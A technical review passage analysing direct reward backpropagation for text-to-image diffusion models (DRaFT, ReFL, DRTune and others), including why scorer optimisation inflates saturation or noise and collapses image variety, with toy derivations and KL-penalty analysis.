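| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

The full chain gives the exact gradient of the objective but produced the smallest gain in score. DRaFT-1 discards 49 of the 50 gradient terms, yet its gain was more than twice as large. Because every version had the same number of updates, the table shows how fast each one's score rises, but not where it would end up with unlimited training.

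The gains are also suspiciously large. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best unmodified generator in the same comparison, scored 0.2786, which is 0.0091 above Stable Diffusion 1.4. The gain at $K=5$ is almost nine times that. A few hours of fine-tuning are unlikely to have improved the pictures by nearly nine times the difference between two generations of models. Much of the rise is therefore probably outside the range where the score had been compared with people's choices.

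Exploding gradients explain much of the poor result at full depth. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's length grows with $K$. Wu and colleagues saw it rise rapidly from about $K=15$ on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Dou and colleagues saw the same growth on that model in 2025. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set limit, helped full-depth training considerably when the limit was very tight, though a gap remained. DRaFT-1 trained almost equally well with limits from 0.001 to 1,000. In Wu and colleagues' tests, full-depth DRaFT failed to learn until they added DRTune's stop-gradient, after which it trained normally. The same change roughly halved the number of iterations AlignProp needed.

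Clark and colleagues also measured the angle between the DRaFT-1 gradient and the gradients for larger $K$. Beyond $K=30$ the two are almost at right angles. This looks as if training through the last step must be heading somewhere unrelated to the true objective, but the explosion alone could produce it. The deeper gradient is the DRaFT-1 gradient $g_1$ plus the contributions of earlier steps, which can be written as $g_1+e$. If $e$ is fifty times as long as $g_1$ and unrelated to it, the angle between $g_1$ and the sum is about 89 degrees. Yet a small step along $g_1$ still raises the score, at a rate of

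$$g_1\cdot(g_1+e)\approx \|g_1\|^2 .$$

The last-step gradient can therefore be a small, reliable component of a large, erratic one.

Xu and colleagues reported that training through the last step was very unstable and gave bad results, which is why ReFL picks its step at random. Dou and colleagues found that it worked at first but became unstable later in training, with some harm to the pictures' content. They used the same learning rate as Clark and colleagues' small experiments but a weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.1. Weight decay pulls the adapter towards zero and the generator back towards its original state, so the weaker decay might explain some of the disagreement between the two groups. However, Clark and colleagues describe weight decay as helpful rather than critical, and their own generators also eventually collapsed when trained against the aesthetic predictor.

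### Do late steps favour colour and texture?

To explain the drift in these images, Shen and colleagues argue that early denoising steps set a picture's coarse structure, while late steps refine high-frequency details such as texture and colour. Methods that train only the late steps can therefore raise the score only through those details, where a scorer's biases do the most damage.

There is good evidence that early and late steps affect different features. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched a trained adapter off during one range of steps at a time. Switching it off in early steps mostly changed what the picture showed, while doing so in late steps changed its fine detail. Wu and colleagues built a reward for mirror symmetry, using the average difference between a picture and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the pixel values so that a blank picture would not score best. Lower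 values mean more symmetry. After two hours of training on four processors, DRTune reached 0.055, while ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp all stayed between 0.725 and 0.784. Symmetry depends on the layout, and the methods that train mainly late steps could not change the layout enough. AlignProp does reach early steps, but it was so slow that it had made little progress on most rewards when the time ran out.

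To test the second half of the argument, Shen and colleagues used Direct-Align to train three versions of FLUX against PickScore: one on the noisiest quarter of the process, one on the least noisy quarter, and one on all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three images and marked the worst one if any were too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Images from the version trained on the least noisy quarter were marked much more often than those from the version trained on the noisiest quarter, and the version trained on the whole process fell in between.

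This supports the claim, but the result has two possible explanations. Late-step training may favour bad features, or it may just raise PickScore faster, so that the late-trained generator had been optimised further by the time the annotators saw its images. Comparing the three generators at equal PickScore would distinguish between these explanations. A single question also covered saturation, smoothness and missing detail, so the annotators' marks cannot show whether colour and texture change in the same way.

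Other results count against the claim. Without the paired reward that Shen and colleagues later added, annotators rated 5.9% of Direct-Align's images excellent for realism, compared with 8.3% for DRaFT-LV and 8.2% for unmodified FLUX. The two trained generators had almost the same HPSv2.1 scores, so reaching the early steps and discounting the late ones did not by itself make the images more realistic. DRTune also trains early steps, and it averaged 10.36 on the aesthetic predictor, higher than any method it was compared with, although the predictor's ratings are supposed to stop at 10. When the gradient reaches more steps, it has more ways to raise the score, including to values above any rating a person could give.

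The argument also wrongly assumes that training the last step changes only that step. All steps share one set of weights, so a change learned at the end carries over to steps that received no gradient. Clark and colleagues tested this with an adapter trained by truncated backpropagation, running the original network first and switching the adapter on for the last $M$ steps. The images changed little with $M=2$, and changed substantially only when the adapter was active for at least 10 to 20 steps. When they instead used the adapter early and switched it off later, early use also mattered.

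The DDIM rule suggests how large this carry-over could be. Suppose the adapter adds the same shift $d$ to the predicted noise at every step. Dividing the rule by $\alpha_{t-1}$ and adding up the steps gives a total change in the finished latent of

$$\Delta x_0=-\frac{\sigma_T}{\alpha_T}\,d,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad -\frac{\sigma_1}{\alpha_1}\,d$$

from the last step alone. If the ratio of noise to image is 10 at the start and 0.05 at the last step, the same shift moves the latent 200 times as far when it acts throughout. The real factor is probably smaller, because later steps see the altered latent and may correct some of the change. Even so, a push that is almost invisible in the step where the network learned it can become obvious in the picture.

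The frequency argument fits texture better than overall colour, because a tint across the whole image is a very low-frequency feature. The network can also apply a tint at any noise level, whereas it can sharpen fur only once some fur is visible. Late-step training may therefore amplify colour because colour shifts transfer easily to the other denoising steps. Measuring saturation while switching the adapter on at different steps would test this.

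### Why a minor preference can dominate

Some image features are easier for a generator to change than others, and a gradient step tends to change those features more. The following toy example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a picture has three features, and the generator controls each with its own parameter $p$. The value of a feature is $f=g\,p$, where the gain $g$ measures how strongly the feature responds to its parameter. The scorer is linear and adds up $w f$ over the features. The slope of the score with respect to a parameter is then $wg$, so one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameter by $\eta w g$. The feature moves by

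$$\Delta f = g\cdot\eta w g=\eta\,w\,g^2,$$

and the score rises by $w\,\Delta f$.

| Feature | Scorer's weight $w$ | Gain $g$ | Movement in one step | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.3 | 10 | $30\eta$ | $9\eta$ |
| Composition | 0.6 | 1 | $0.6\eta$ | $0.36\eta$ |
| A scorer defect | 0.05 | 30 | $45\eta$ | $2.25\eta$ |

The scorer gives composition twice the weight of saturation, but saturation changes 50 times as much. The defect has the smallest weight and changes the most. Saturation accounts for about 78% of the rise in score, the defect for 19% and composition for 3%. Ranking the features by their contribution to the score would therefore put the defect well behind saturation, even though the defect changes more.

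Now suppose people do like richer colour up to a point, and that their true preference for a saturation of $s$ is

$$0.3s-0.05s^2 .$$

For small changes, the true preference is close to the scorer's $0.3s$. With $\eta=0.1$, the first step raises saturation to 3, where the true preference peaks at 0.45. The second step raises it to 6, where the true preference is back to zero but the scorer's term is 1.8. Composition moves by only 0.12 over the same two steps. If training stopped after the first step, people would get the best colour available but almost no improvement in composition.

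How far a feature moves depends on how easily the generator can change it, as well as on the weight the scorer gives it. A large change in saturation therefore does not show that the scorer gives saturation a large weight. The symmetry experiment is an extreme case from a real model. The reward depended only on symmetry, but the late-step methods barely changed how symmetric the images were, so their gain for that feature was close to zero.

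In a real network the features do not have separate parameters. The corresponding formula for a single image is

$$\Delta x\approx\eta\,J J^{\top}\nabla_x r,\qquad J=\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta},$$

and $J$ appears twice for the same reason that $g$ is squared. The weights respond most along directions that affect the picture strongly, and those responses then have a strong effect on the picture.

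The experiments above mostly used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. In the toy example, every parameter would move by about $\eta$ per step, and the features would move by $10\eta$, $\eta$ and $30\eta$. Each feature's movement would be proportional to its gain instead of its gain squared, and would depend only on the sign of the scorer's weight. The defect would therefore move three times as far as saturation, however small the scorer's weight on it. The effect is less clear-cut in a real network because each parameter affects many features.

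A similar result holds for guidance by a reward, which steers each image during generation and leaves the weights alone. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, analysed a case they could solve exactly, in which the generator's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. Along any direction, the result depends on $u$, the reward's strength multiplied by the variance of the generator's outputs in that direction. Ideal guidance moves the average output a fraction

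$$\frac{2u}{1+2u}$$

of the way to the target. At $u=0.1$ this is 17%, and at $u=1$ it is 67%. Features that already vary a lot between outputs therefore move furthest, even when nothing goes wrong.

Practical methods go further because they estimate the effect on the final image from a few samples. With one sample, the average at $u=1$ overshoots the target by about 8%, and the variance falls to 14% of its original value instead of 33%. Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that this approximation can cause reward hacking even when the reward is as simple as a squared distance. Their theory does not cover fine-tuning, but it also predicts that how a feature moves depends on the generator as well as the reward.

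### What shared weights favour

A pixel gradient is specific to one image. It may point toward making the sky slightly more orange and adding irregular light and dark dots to a wall. The adapter uses the same weights for every prompt and noise sample, so they can store only changes that raise the score across many images.

A simple calculation shows how strongly training filters out the image-specific parts of the gradient. Suppose each image's contribution to the weights has a common part of length 1 and an image-specific part of length 10 that points in a random direction. Clark and colleagues' small experiments used 2,000 updates of four images each, or 8,000 images in all. Over those images, the common parts add up to a length of 8,000, while the specific parts mostly cancel and add up to about $10\sqrt{8{,}000}\approx 890$. The common part is a tenth as long as the specific part for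 each image, but about nine times as long in the total. The specific parts would cancel less if the same few images were used repeatedly.

There is some evidence that real pixel gradients contain a large specific part. Clark and colleagues tried a version of DRaFT-LV that saved computation by calculating the pixel gradient once and reusing it for the re-denoised copies of the same image. Training became unstable, and the model did not learn effectively. They suggest that the gradient may differ between copies, even though the copies differ only by the small amount of noise added in the last step.

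Experiments on fooling image classifiers show that optimising the noise for each image and fine-tuning the generator can produce very different changes. Dou and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of individual images until a classifier mislabelled them. This worked for 96% of the images, and the changes were hard to see. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator so that a classifier of the same type would label its pictures of mice, for example, as cats. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. Part of the difference comes from the limit Dou and colleagues set on how far the noise could move, and the two studies used different generators. Still, shared weights can store a general rule such as "put cat fur on the animal", but not a separate invisible pattern for every picture.

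All images share the same change in the generator's weights, though it can produce different pixels in each one. For example, an adapter that strengthens edges alters each picture in different places. Because the change is shared, fine-tuning tends to produce a recognisable style. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on only 45 animal names, and it applied the same style to other subjects. After a much larger run, their model sometimes drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

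Averaging gradients over many images protects against the scorer's defects only when those defects differ from image to image. If a faint texture raises the score on every image, fine-tuning amplifies it as steadily as it amplifies richer colour, whether or not any rater liked the texture.

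## Changes in colour, brightness and fine detail

Most descriptions of how colour and detail change under direct reward backpropagation come from researchers looking at sample images. Only a few come from measurements, which usually combine several properties in one number.

Two groups report relevant results on models other than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) proposed a policy-gradient method and, for comparison, trained Stable Diffusion 2 against ImageReward with ReFL and DRaFT-LV. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a new generator of the same name against HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT.

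| Scorer | Generator | Reported change | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | more colourful, less photorealistic | Clark and colleagues | sample images |
| HPSv2 and PickScore, adapters added together | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | more saturated, more detailed | Clark and colleagues | sample images |
| HPSv2 | not named | reddish tones | Shen and colleagues | none given |
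| PickScore | not named | purple images | Shen and colleagues | none given |
| ImageReward | not named | overexposed regions | Shen and colleagues | none given |
| HPSv2.1 | FLUX.1-dev | less realistic after ReFL, unchanged after DRaFT-LV | Shen and colleagues | human ratings |
| PickScore | FLUX.1-dev | too saturated, too smooth or short of detail | Shen and colleagues | human judgements, one question for all three faults |
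| ImageReward | Stable Diffusion 2 | too much detail, high-frequency noise | Zhang and colleagues | sample images |
| HPSv2 | DiT-Air | very high scores for some poor images | Chen and colleagues | observation during training |

### Stronger colour and less realism

Clark and colleagues described the pictures from the generator trained against HPSv2 as colourful and less photorealistic after comparing them with pictures from generators trained against PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. The pictures were quite different, and the comparison by eye is fair because all three generators used the same animal prompts and starting noise. Without a saturation measurement, however, it cannot show whether the colours had become more saturated than people like.

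Their benchmark scores offer some indirect evidence of a loss of photorealism. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.2727 on photograph prompts and 0.2666 on painting prompts. After training with DRaFT-LV against HPSv2, it scored 0.3480 on photographs and 0.3560 on paintings, and photographs fell from the highest-scoring of the four prompt categories to the lowest. With PickScore as the training scorer, photographs still scored highest, at 0.2923. HPSv2 compares the image with the prompt, so a painterly picture should lose points when the prompt asks for a photograph. Photographs may also have fallen in the ranking because their prompts leave less room for a high score.

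PickScore training reduced photorealism too. Clark and colleagues published unselected samples from generators trained against HPSv2 and against PickScore, and describe both sets as overfitted, with less variety and less realism. For a longer run against a mix of scorers, they made the published samples with the adapter at 0.75 of its strength, so those pictures show less change than the training produced.

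They also added the HPSv2 and PickScore adapters together, at up to full strength each, and found the images more saturated and detailed than the originals. If both adapters strengthen colour, combining them may produce more saturated images than either scorer would alone.

Shen and colleagues had people rate the realism of FLUX images, with five annotators for each of 500 prompts. Annotators lowered an image's rating by one level for each fault on a list that included oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, abnormal highlights along edges and overly simple texture. The share of images they rated excellent fell from 8.2% to 5.5% after fine-tuning with ReFL, but barely changed with DRaFT-LV. The fall under ReFL is clearly statistically significant if the five ratings of each image were independent, but borderline if they always agreed.

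Both methods trained against HPSv2.1 and raised the score by similar amounts, from 0.289 to 0.298 for ReFL and 0.296 for DRaFT-LV, but realism fell with only one of them. The fault that caused this loss cannot be identified from the ratings, because an oversaturated apple and a waxy face each lower the rating by one level.

Chen and colleagues took more precautions. They trained on the 2,000 prompts for which their generator scored worst, using 4,800 updates of 64 images. HPSv2 still gave some poor images very high scores, so they stopped training early. They report that the final generator produced fewer structural artefacts and more appealing pictures. They do not describe the poor images, which could have had garish colours, broken shapes or some other fault.

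They also measured FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images using features from an image-recognition network and is higher when the two differ more. FID rose from 13.0 to 22.5 when they trained the generator on about a thousand carefully chosen pictures without any scorer gradient, then to 32.2 during the HPSv2 stage that followed. A deliberate change of style can therefore cause a rise of this size, and the rise does not show whether colour, texture or subject matter changed.

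### Red, purple and overexposed images

Shen and colleagues make the most specific claims about colour. They state that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed regions. They make these claims in one sentence of their introduction, with citations that serve to identify the scorers, not to support the claims. The citation for HPSv2 is to the paper on its predecessor. They report no measurements of hue or exposure in their experiments or supplement, and none of their figure captions supports the claims.

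The claim about overexposure may still reflect experience from training many generators. But Zhang and colleagues trained two generators against ImageReward until the score stopped rising, and they report excess detail and noise without mentioning overexposure. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because they were not looking for overexposure.

A tint can also come from what a picture shows. Clark and colleagues searched for wording that would raise the aesthetic predictor's score without any fine-tuning. The best wording asked for a beautiful oil painting of an animal with "cinematic lighting, golden hour light". The low sun, the paint or both may have raised the score, but such a picture is also warmer in colour. A generator trained against a scorer that rates such pictures highly could produce more sunsets, and a viewer might describe the result as a reddish tint. Checking whether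 a white wall turns orange in every scene or only at sunset would distinguish a learned tint from a change in lighting.

Colour measurements could test these claims cheaply. The CIELAB system describes each pixel by its lightness $L$, its position $a$ between green and red, and its position $b$ between blue and yellow. A reddish tint raises the average of $a$, while a purple one raises $a$ and lowers $b$. Colour strength is

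$$C=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

Average colour strength can rise without any tint. If the reds and greens in a picture strengthen equally, the average of $a$ stays the same while the average of $C$ rises. The observations about HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 support the claim that images become more colourful, but not that they become redder. Overexposure is a separate change that would show up as a larger share of pixels at or near maximum brightness.

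Shen and colleagues, citing the work on the policy-gradient method DanceGRPO, also mention that some developers combine HPSv2.1 with a CLIP score because HPSv2.1 tends towards oversaturation and CLIP towards underexposure. This combination could leave the generator with dark, strongly coloured images, since darkening a picture does not necessarily make it less saturated.

### What happens when the reward is known

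With a learned scorer, researchers have to work backwards from the images to guess which property the gradient is increasing. Clark and colleagues also ran experiments where the formula defines the rewarded property exactly. In one, they rewarded images that survive JPEG compression well:

$$r(x)=-\lVert x-d(c(x))\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ compresses the image, here by a fixed factor of four, and $d$ decompresses it. The reward is highest when the decompressed image is identical to the original.

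JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of smooth and rapidly alternating patterns. It then rounds their strengths, usually more coarsely for the rapid patterns. This removes much of the texture from a block of grass but almost nothing from a block of plain sky. Standard JPEG software does not provide gradients, so the algorithm was rewritten in a form that does.

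The fine-tuned generator drew its subjects with little fine detail and placed them on plain, single-colour backgrounds. The reward formula does not distinguish subject from background, but the prompt still asked for an animal, so the background was probably the easiest large area to simplify. A reward that responds only to pixel patterns can therefore produce what looks like a preference for a type of composition, such as studio portraits.

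Reversing the sign of the reward produced the opposite result, with dense, high-frequency texture in both subject and background. Training too long with the reversed reward made the texture very strong, and the pictures lost much of their meaning; one octopus had more than eight arms.

The reward has no term for an octopus's arms. Extra arms add edges and suckers, which are hard to compress, so they may have appeared because they raised the reward. Alternatively, training may have changed the weights so much that the generator could no longer draw an octopus correctly. In either case, a malformed animal does not show that the scorer rewards malformation itself.

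Another of their rewards raised contrast without targeting it. It scored images by their squared pixel differences from copies of themselves rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and it produced stylised black-and-white pictures. If one pixel has brightness $u$ and the pixel that lands on it after rotation has brightness $v$, both between 0 and 1, then $(u-v)^2$ is largest when one is 0 and the other is 1, so the reward pushes pixels towards the extremes.

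The same formula would give an equally high reward for pure red against pure cyan, since these also differ by the maximum amount in all three colour channels. The reward therefore explains the contrast but not the absence of colour. The absence of colour probably came from the generator, which may produce black-and-white pictures more easily than red-and-cyan ones. Similarly, a fine-tuned generator could tend towards purple or red because the scorer rewards any strong colour and the generator determines the hue.

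These experiments also suggest using JPEG error to measure detail. Comparing the error of images generated from the same prompt and noise before and after training would show whether a learned scorer had made them simpler or more intricate. The comparison would not distinguish good texture from bad, because fur and film grain both compress poorly.

### Do the images gain detail or lose it?

Reports on fine detail conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. Shen and colleagues state that the popular scorers give higher scores to smooth images with little detail, and cite Ba and colleagues and the makers of FLUX.1 Krea, a later version of FLUX, for the same view.

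The disagreement is partly about what "detail" means. Ba and colleagues call a picture more detailed when it has richer content, made from a longer prompt. Their scoring paradox also concerns unmodified generators, and it was very small for HPSv2 and PickScore. Shen and colleagues told their annotators to look for complex texture, such as leaves that a viewer can tell apart. Zhang and colleagues mean fine patterns that make the picture look noisy. A portrait of a knight with densely engraved armour, a plastic-smooth face and grain in the sky could count as more or less detailed than the original, depending on the definition.

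The experiments also differ in scorer, generator and length of training. Zhang and colleagues used ImageReward and Stable Diffusion 2, with about 1.5 million training prompts. In their experiments, DRaFT took about 4,000 updates to converge. Each update used three images on each of 128 processors, for a total of about 1.5 million generated images, compared with 160,000 in the 10,000-step runs by Clark and colleagues. A weak preference for texture therefore had much more time to build up in the runs by Zhang and colleagues.

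Their examples exaggerate the effect somewhat, because two of the three prompts in their extended illustration of ReFL explicitly ask for a highly or extremely detailed picture. The third, for a cyberpunk city in the style of the artist Moebius, does not. The noise appeared even though ReFL mixes in the original training objective.

A held-out scorer may reveal little about such noise. On prompts from DiffusionDB, ReFL raised the ImageReward score from 0.170 to 1.290 and the aesthetic predictor's score from 5.783 to 5.845. DRaFT reached 0.818 on ImageReward, while its aesthetic score fell slightly to 5.645. Yet when people compared the results of five fine-tuning methods, DRaFT ranked third and ReFL fourth, even though ReFL had scored higher on both measures.

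The evidence for smoothness is less direct. Shen and colleagues attribute the faults in their late-step PickScore training to a preference for smooth images, but their annotators did not mark smoothness separately from the other faults. Annotators in their main study did rate detail separately, but the main results table gives only realism, aesthetics and overall quality, so it does not show whether ReFL and DRaFT-LV removed detail from FLUX's images.

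Differences between scorers cannot fully explain the disagreement. Shen and colleagues associate HPSv2 and PickScore with smoothness, but Clark and colleagues got more detailed images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with these scorers. Their larger run, which added a small contribution from the aesthetic predictor, also increased detail. The same scorers may therefore add detail to the plain images of an older generator but add little to those of a newer one that already produces elaborate scenes.

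FLUX also had a high ImageReward score before any fine-tuning. It averaged 1.115, not far below the 1.290 that Stable Diffusion 2 reached after ReFL, although the prompts were different. A high score therefore does not require high-frequency noise. Stable Diffusion 2's score may have depended on this noise because fine-tuning could not improve its images enough in other ways. FLUX's realism ratings were low before fine-tuning, and DRaFT-LV left them almost unchanged, so some of the smoothness in the fine-tuned model's images may have been there from the start.

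Scores also rose much less in the FLUX runs. HPSv2.1 rose by less than 0.01, whereas HPSv2 rose by about 0.08 in the long runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though this comparison is rough because the two versions may not share a scale. Shen and colleagues also applied DeQA, a network that estimates visible degradation. It gave 4.292 for the original FLUX, 4.299 after ReFL and 4.236 after DRaFT-LV, so it detected no large increase in noise or blur. DeQA did no better than guessing when Hong and colleagues tested it on malformed objects, but noise and blur are closer to what such networks are meant to detect.

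Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, also argue that preference training in the late denoising steps mainly amplifies local details. They support this with a theorem that, for a perfectly trained generator, uncertainty about the finished image shrinks as denoising proceeds. Near the end, mostly fine texture is still undecided. Their experiments use policy-gradient training, but the theorem concerns the denoising process itself. It predicts where the changes will occur but not their direction, so a scorer could make the remaining texture grainier or smoother.

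HPSv2 cannot detect the finest textures because it rates a shrunken copy of the image, in which each pixel is as wide as about 2.3 pixels of a 512-pixel original. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, so any pattern that repeats more often than every 4.6 original pixels mostly averages out, provided the resizing smooths the image properly. If ImageReward's input is about as small, its gradient could directly encourage only the coarser part of the noise that Zhang and colleagues saw. Finer grain would be a by-product of other changes to the weights, and ImageReward could not penalise it.

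The reports are therefore compatible. Long training of an older generator against ImageReward added noise, while shorter training of FLUX against PickScore produced some combination of smoothness, missing detail and excess colour. Because the scorer, generator and training length all differed, these experiments cannot show which of them caused the different results. Training FLUX against ImageReward and Stable Diffusion 2 against PickScore, for the same number of images, would begin to separate their effects.

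## Uniform style and weaker prompt fidelity

Fine-tuning against a scorer also makes different noise samples produce similar pictures, spreads one style across unrelated subjects, and stops some requests in the prompt from having an effect. The loss of variety has a mathematical explanation that holds for almost any scorer, but the loss of agreement with the prompt depends much more on which scorer the trainer uses.

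### The collapse on animal prompts

Clark and colleagues saw the clearest loss of variety in their small experiment with the LAION aesthetic predictor, where pictures of 45 animals became nearly identical. The experiment compared methods including ReFL and several versions of DRaFT, and a run took about an hour and a half on four TPU processors.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to keep the pictures varied. First, they applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, switching off a random selection of its units each time it ran, so the generator was trained against a slightly different scorer at every update. Even at a dropout rate of 0.95, which leaves about one unit in twenty active, the pictures still lost their variety.

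The second was an extra reward for differences between the pictures in a training batch. Comparing every pair would have been slow, so they reversed the order of the batch and compared each picture with the one that took its place. A batch of four then gives two pairs instead of six. They measured difference by Euclidean distance and by LPIPS, a learned measure that compares the features an image network computes from each picture. Neither gave satisfactory results. A large weight on the LPIPS term made the pictures in a batch differ more, but it lowered the aesthetic score and left some pictures overly stylised.

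The pairing may have limited this reward's effect. If the prompts in a batch are drawn at random from 45 animal names, about 98% of pairs show two different animals. The term then mostly rewards making cat pictures differ from dog pictures, and does little to make two cat pictures differ from each other. A generator could get much of the reward by giving each animal a distinctive look and repeating it for every noise sample.

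### Why maximising the score removes variety

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that collapse follows from the training objective, whatever the scorer. For a fixed prompt $c$, let $p(x)$ be the probability density with which the generator produces picture $x$, and let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score that any picture can get. The expected score then satisfies

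$$\int p(x)\,r(x,c)\,dx \;\le\; r_{\max}\int p(x)\,dx \;=\; r_{\max}.$$

The two sides are equal only if every picture the generator produces scores $r_{\max}$. If only one picture $x^*$ has the top score, the best possible generator always produces $x^*$.

Suppose 99 excellent pictures of a cat each score 7.9 and one scores 8.0. A generator that produces all 100 equally often averages 7.901, while one that produces only the top-scoring picture averages 8.0. The second generator scores better on the objective, although few viewers would notice the difference in quality and most would notice the repetition. If several pictures tie for the top score, any mixture of them scores the same, so the objective neither penalises nor rewards variety among them.

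This result applies to each prompt separately. HPSv2 and PickScore take the prompt as an input, so the top-scoring picture for "cat" should differ from the one for "bridge", and a generator that fully maximised either score would produce one picture per prompt. The aesthetic predictor gives a picture the same score whatever the prompt, so a generator that fully maximised its score would produce the same picture for all 45 animal names.

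Images generated from a single prompt also become similar when the scorer takes the prompt into account. Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL to maximize PickScore, then prompted it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The images from six noise samples lacked the variety of pose and background that the original model produced from the same samples.

The same argument explains why dropout failed. Let $r_u$ be the scorer with a random set of units $u$ switched off. Training then maximises

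$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[r_u(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\tilde r(x)\big],\qquad \tilde r(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(x)\big].$$

The average $\tilde r$ is also a scorer, with its own highest-scoring image. Dropout can change which image that is, but maximizing the objective still concentrates the model's outputs on it.

A reward for differences escapes the argument because it depends on two pictures at once. Suppose a generator chooses between picture A, with score $r_A$, and picture B, with a lower score $r_B$. It also earns a bonus $\lambda d$ whenever two independent draws differ, where $d$ is the distance between A and B and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. If it produces A with probability $q$, the total is

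$$q\,r_A+(1-q)\,r_B+2q(1-q)\lambda d,$$

which is largest at

$$q=\frac12+\frac{r_A-r_B}{4\lambda d},$$

provided that this is below 1. Both pictures survive if the bonus is more than half the difference between their scores. But the generator can also raise the total by increasing $d$, which means making A and B more extreme. That may be why a heavily weighted LPIPS term produced overly stylised pictures.

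Another option is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original distribution of pictures, $p_0$. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log (p/p_0)]$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

To find its maximum, define

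$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r$ and substituting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$, and the second is best when $p=p^*$. The ideal generator therefore keeps every picture the original could produce but makes the high-scoring ones more common. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) base their training methods on versions of this objective that apply to each denoising step.

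How much variety remains depends on $\beta$. Suppose 1% of the original generator's cat pictures are glowing oil paintings that score 7, and the rest are ordinary pictures that score 5. The table shows the share of oil paintings among the ideal generator's cat pictures.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of oil paintings |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% |

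At $\beta=0.2$, almost every cat is an oil painting, but the paintings still differ as much as before because pictures with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. A weak KL penalty can thus let one style dominate while preserving variety within it. Without the penalty, the objective removes that variety too.

Jena and colleagues' proof applies to training that maximises the expected score alone, so their claim that it makes no assumption about the training algorithm is too broad. They name DPO and ReFL as examples alongside DRaFT, but DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected pictures without a separate scorer, comes from the objective with the KL penalty, and ReFL mixes in the original training objective. Clark and colleagues' weight decay also departs from pure maximisation, but only slightly. At their learning rate, it would shrink an adapter weight that received no gradient by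 about 8% over 2,000 updates.

### How much variety the pictures lose

The inequality describes where training would end if it could reach the highest possible score, but real runs stop long before that. Lee and colleagues measured what happens before that point by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the aesthetic predictor on 40 animal prompts, with three random seeds.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | DRaFT | DAV | DAS |
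|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.40 ± 0.01 | 7.22 ± 0.22 | 8.04 ± 0.07 | 7.22 ± 0.01 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| ImageReward | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.64 | 0.95 ± 0.21 | 1.07 ± 0.03 |

The second number in each cell is the standard deviation across seeds. LPIPS distance is the average over pairs of generated pictures, so a lower value means less variety. DAV, Lee and colleagues' own method, searches for high-scoring pictures during generation and then trains the generator to produce similar ones. DAS also searches during generation but leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

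Fine-tuning with DRaFT substantially reduced variety, and the loss was large compared with the differences between seeds. The figures come from the last checkpoint before Lee and colleagues judged the generator to be over-optimised, so they do not include the worst of the collapse.

The LPIPS average covers pictures from all 40 prompts. If each prompt contributes the same number of pictures, only about one pair in forty shows the same animal. The fall from 0.65 to 0.46 therefore mainly means that pictures of different animals looked more alike. Lee and colleagues' sample pictures from DRaFT have repetitive backgrounds, which would have this effect even if the animals stayed recognisable. Curves for pictures from the same prompt also show that DAV preserved more variety than DRaFT.

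FID cannot separate a loss of variety from a change of style, because it also rises when the average features of the pictures move. Jena and colleagues propose comparing only the spread of the features. They compute the variances $\lambda_i$ of the original pictures' features along their main directions of variation, do the same for the fine-tuned pictures to get $\lambda_i'$, and add up the squared differences:

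$$\sum_i(\lambda_i-\lambda_i')^2 .$$

This sum does not change when the average look shifts. LPIPS distance also does not use the original pictures as a reference, but it falls when pictures share colours, lighting or composition.

DAS reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT, 7.22, with no measurable loss of variety, so the original generator can produce varied pictures at that score with the help of a search. The inequality therefore cannot explain why DRaFT had already lost so much variety by then. DRaFT more likely lost variety because all prompts share the adapter's weights. One change that suits many pictures, such as the same warm light or blurred background, raises the average score faster than a separate improvement for each. DAS runs a new search for a high-scoring version of each picture.

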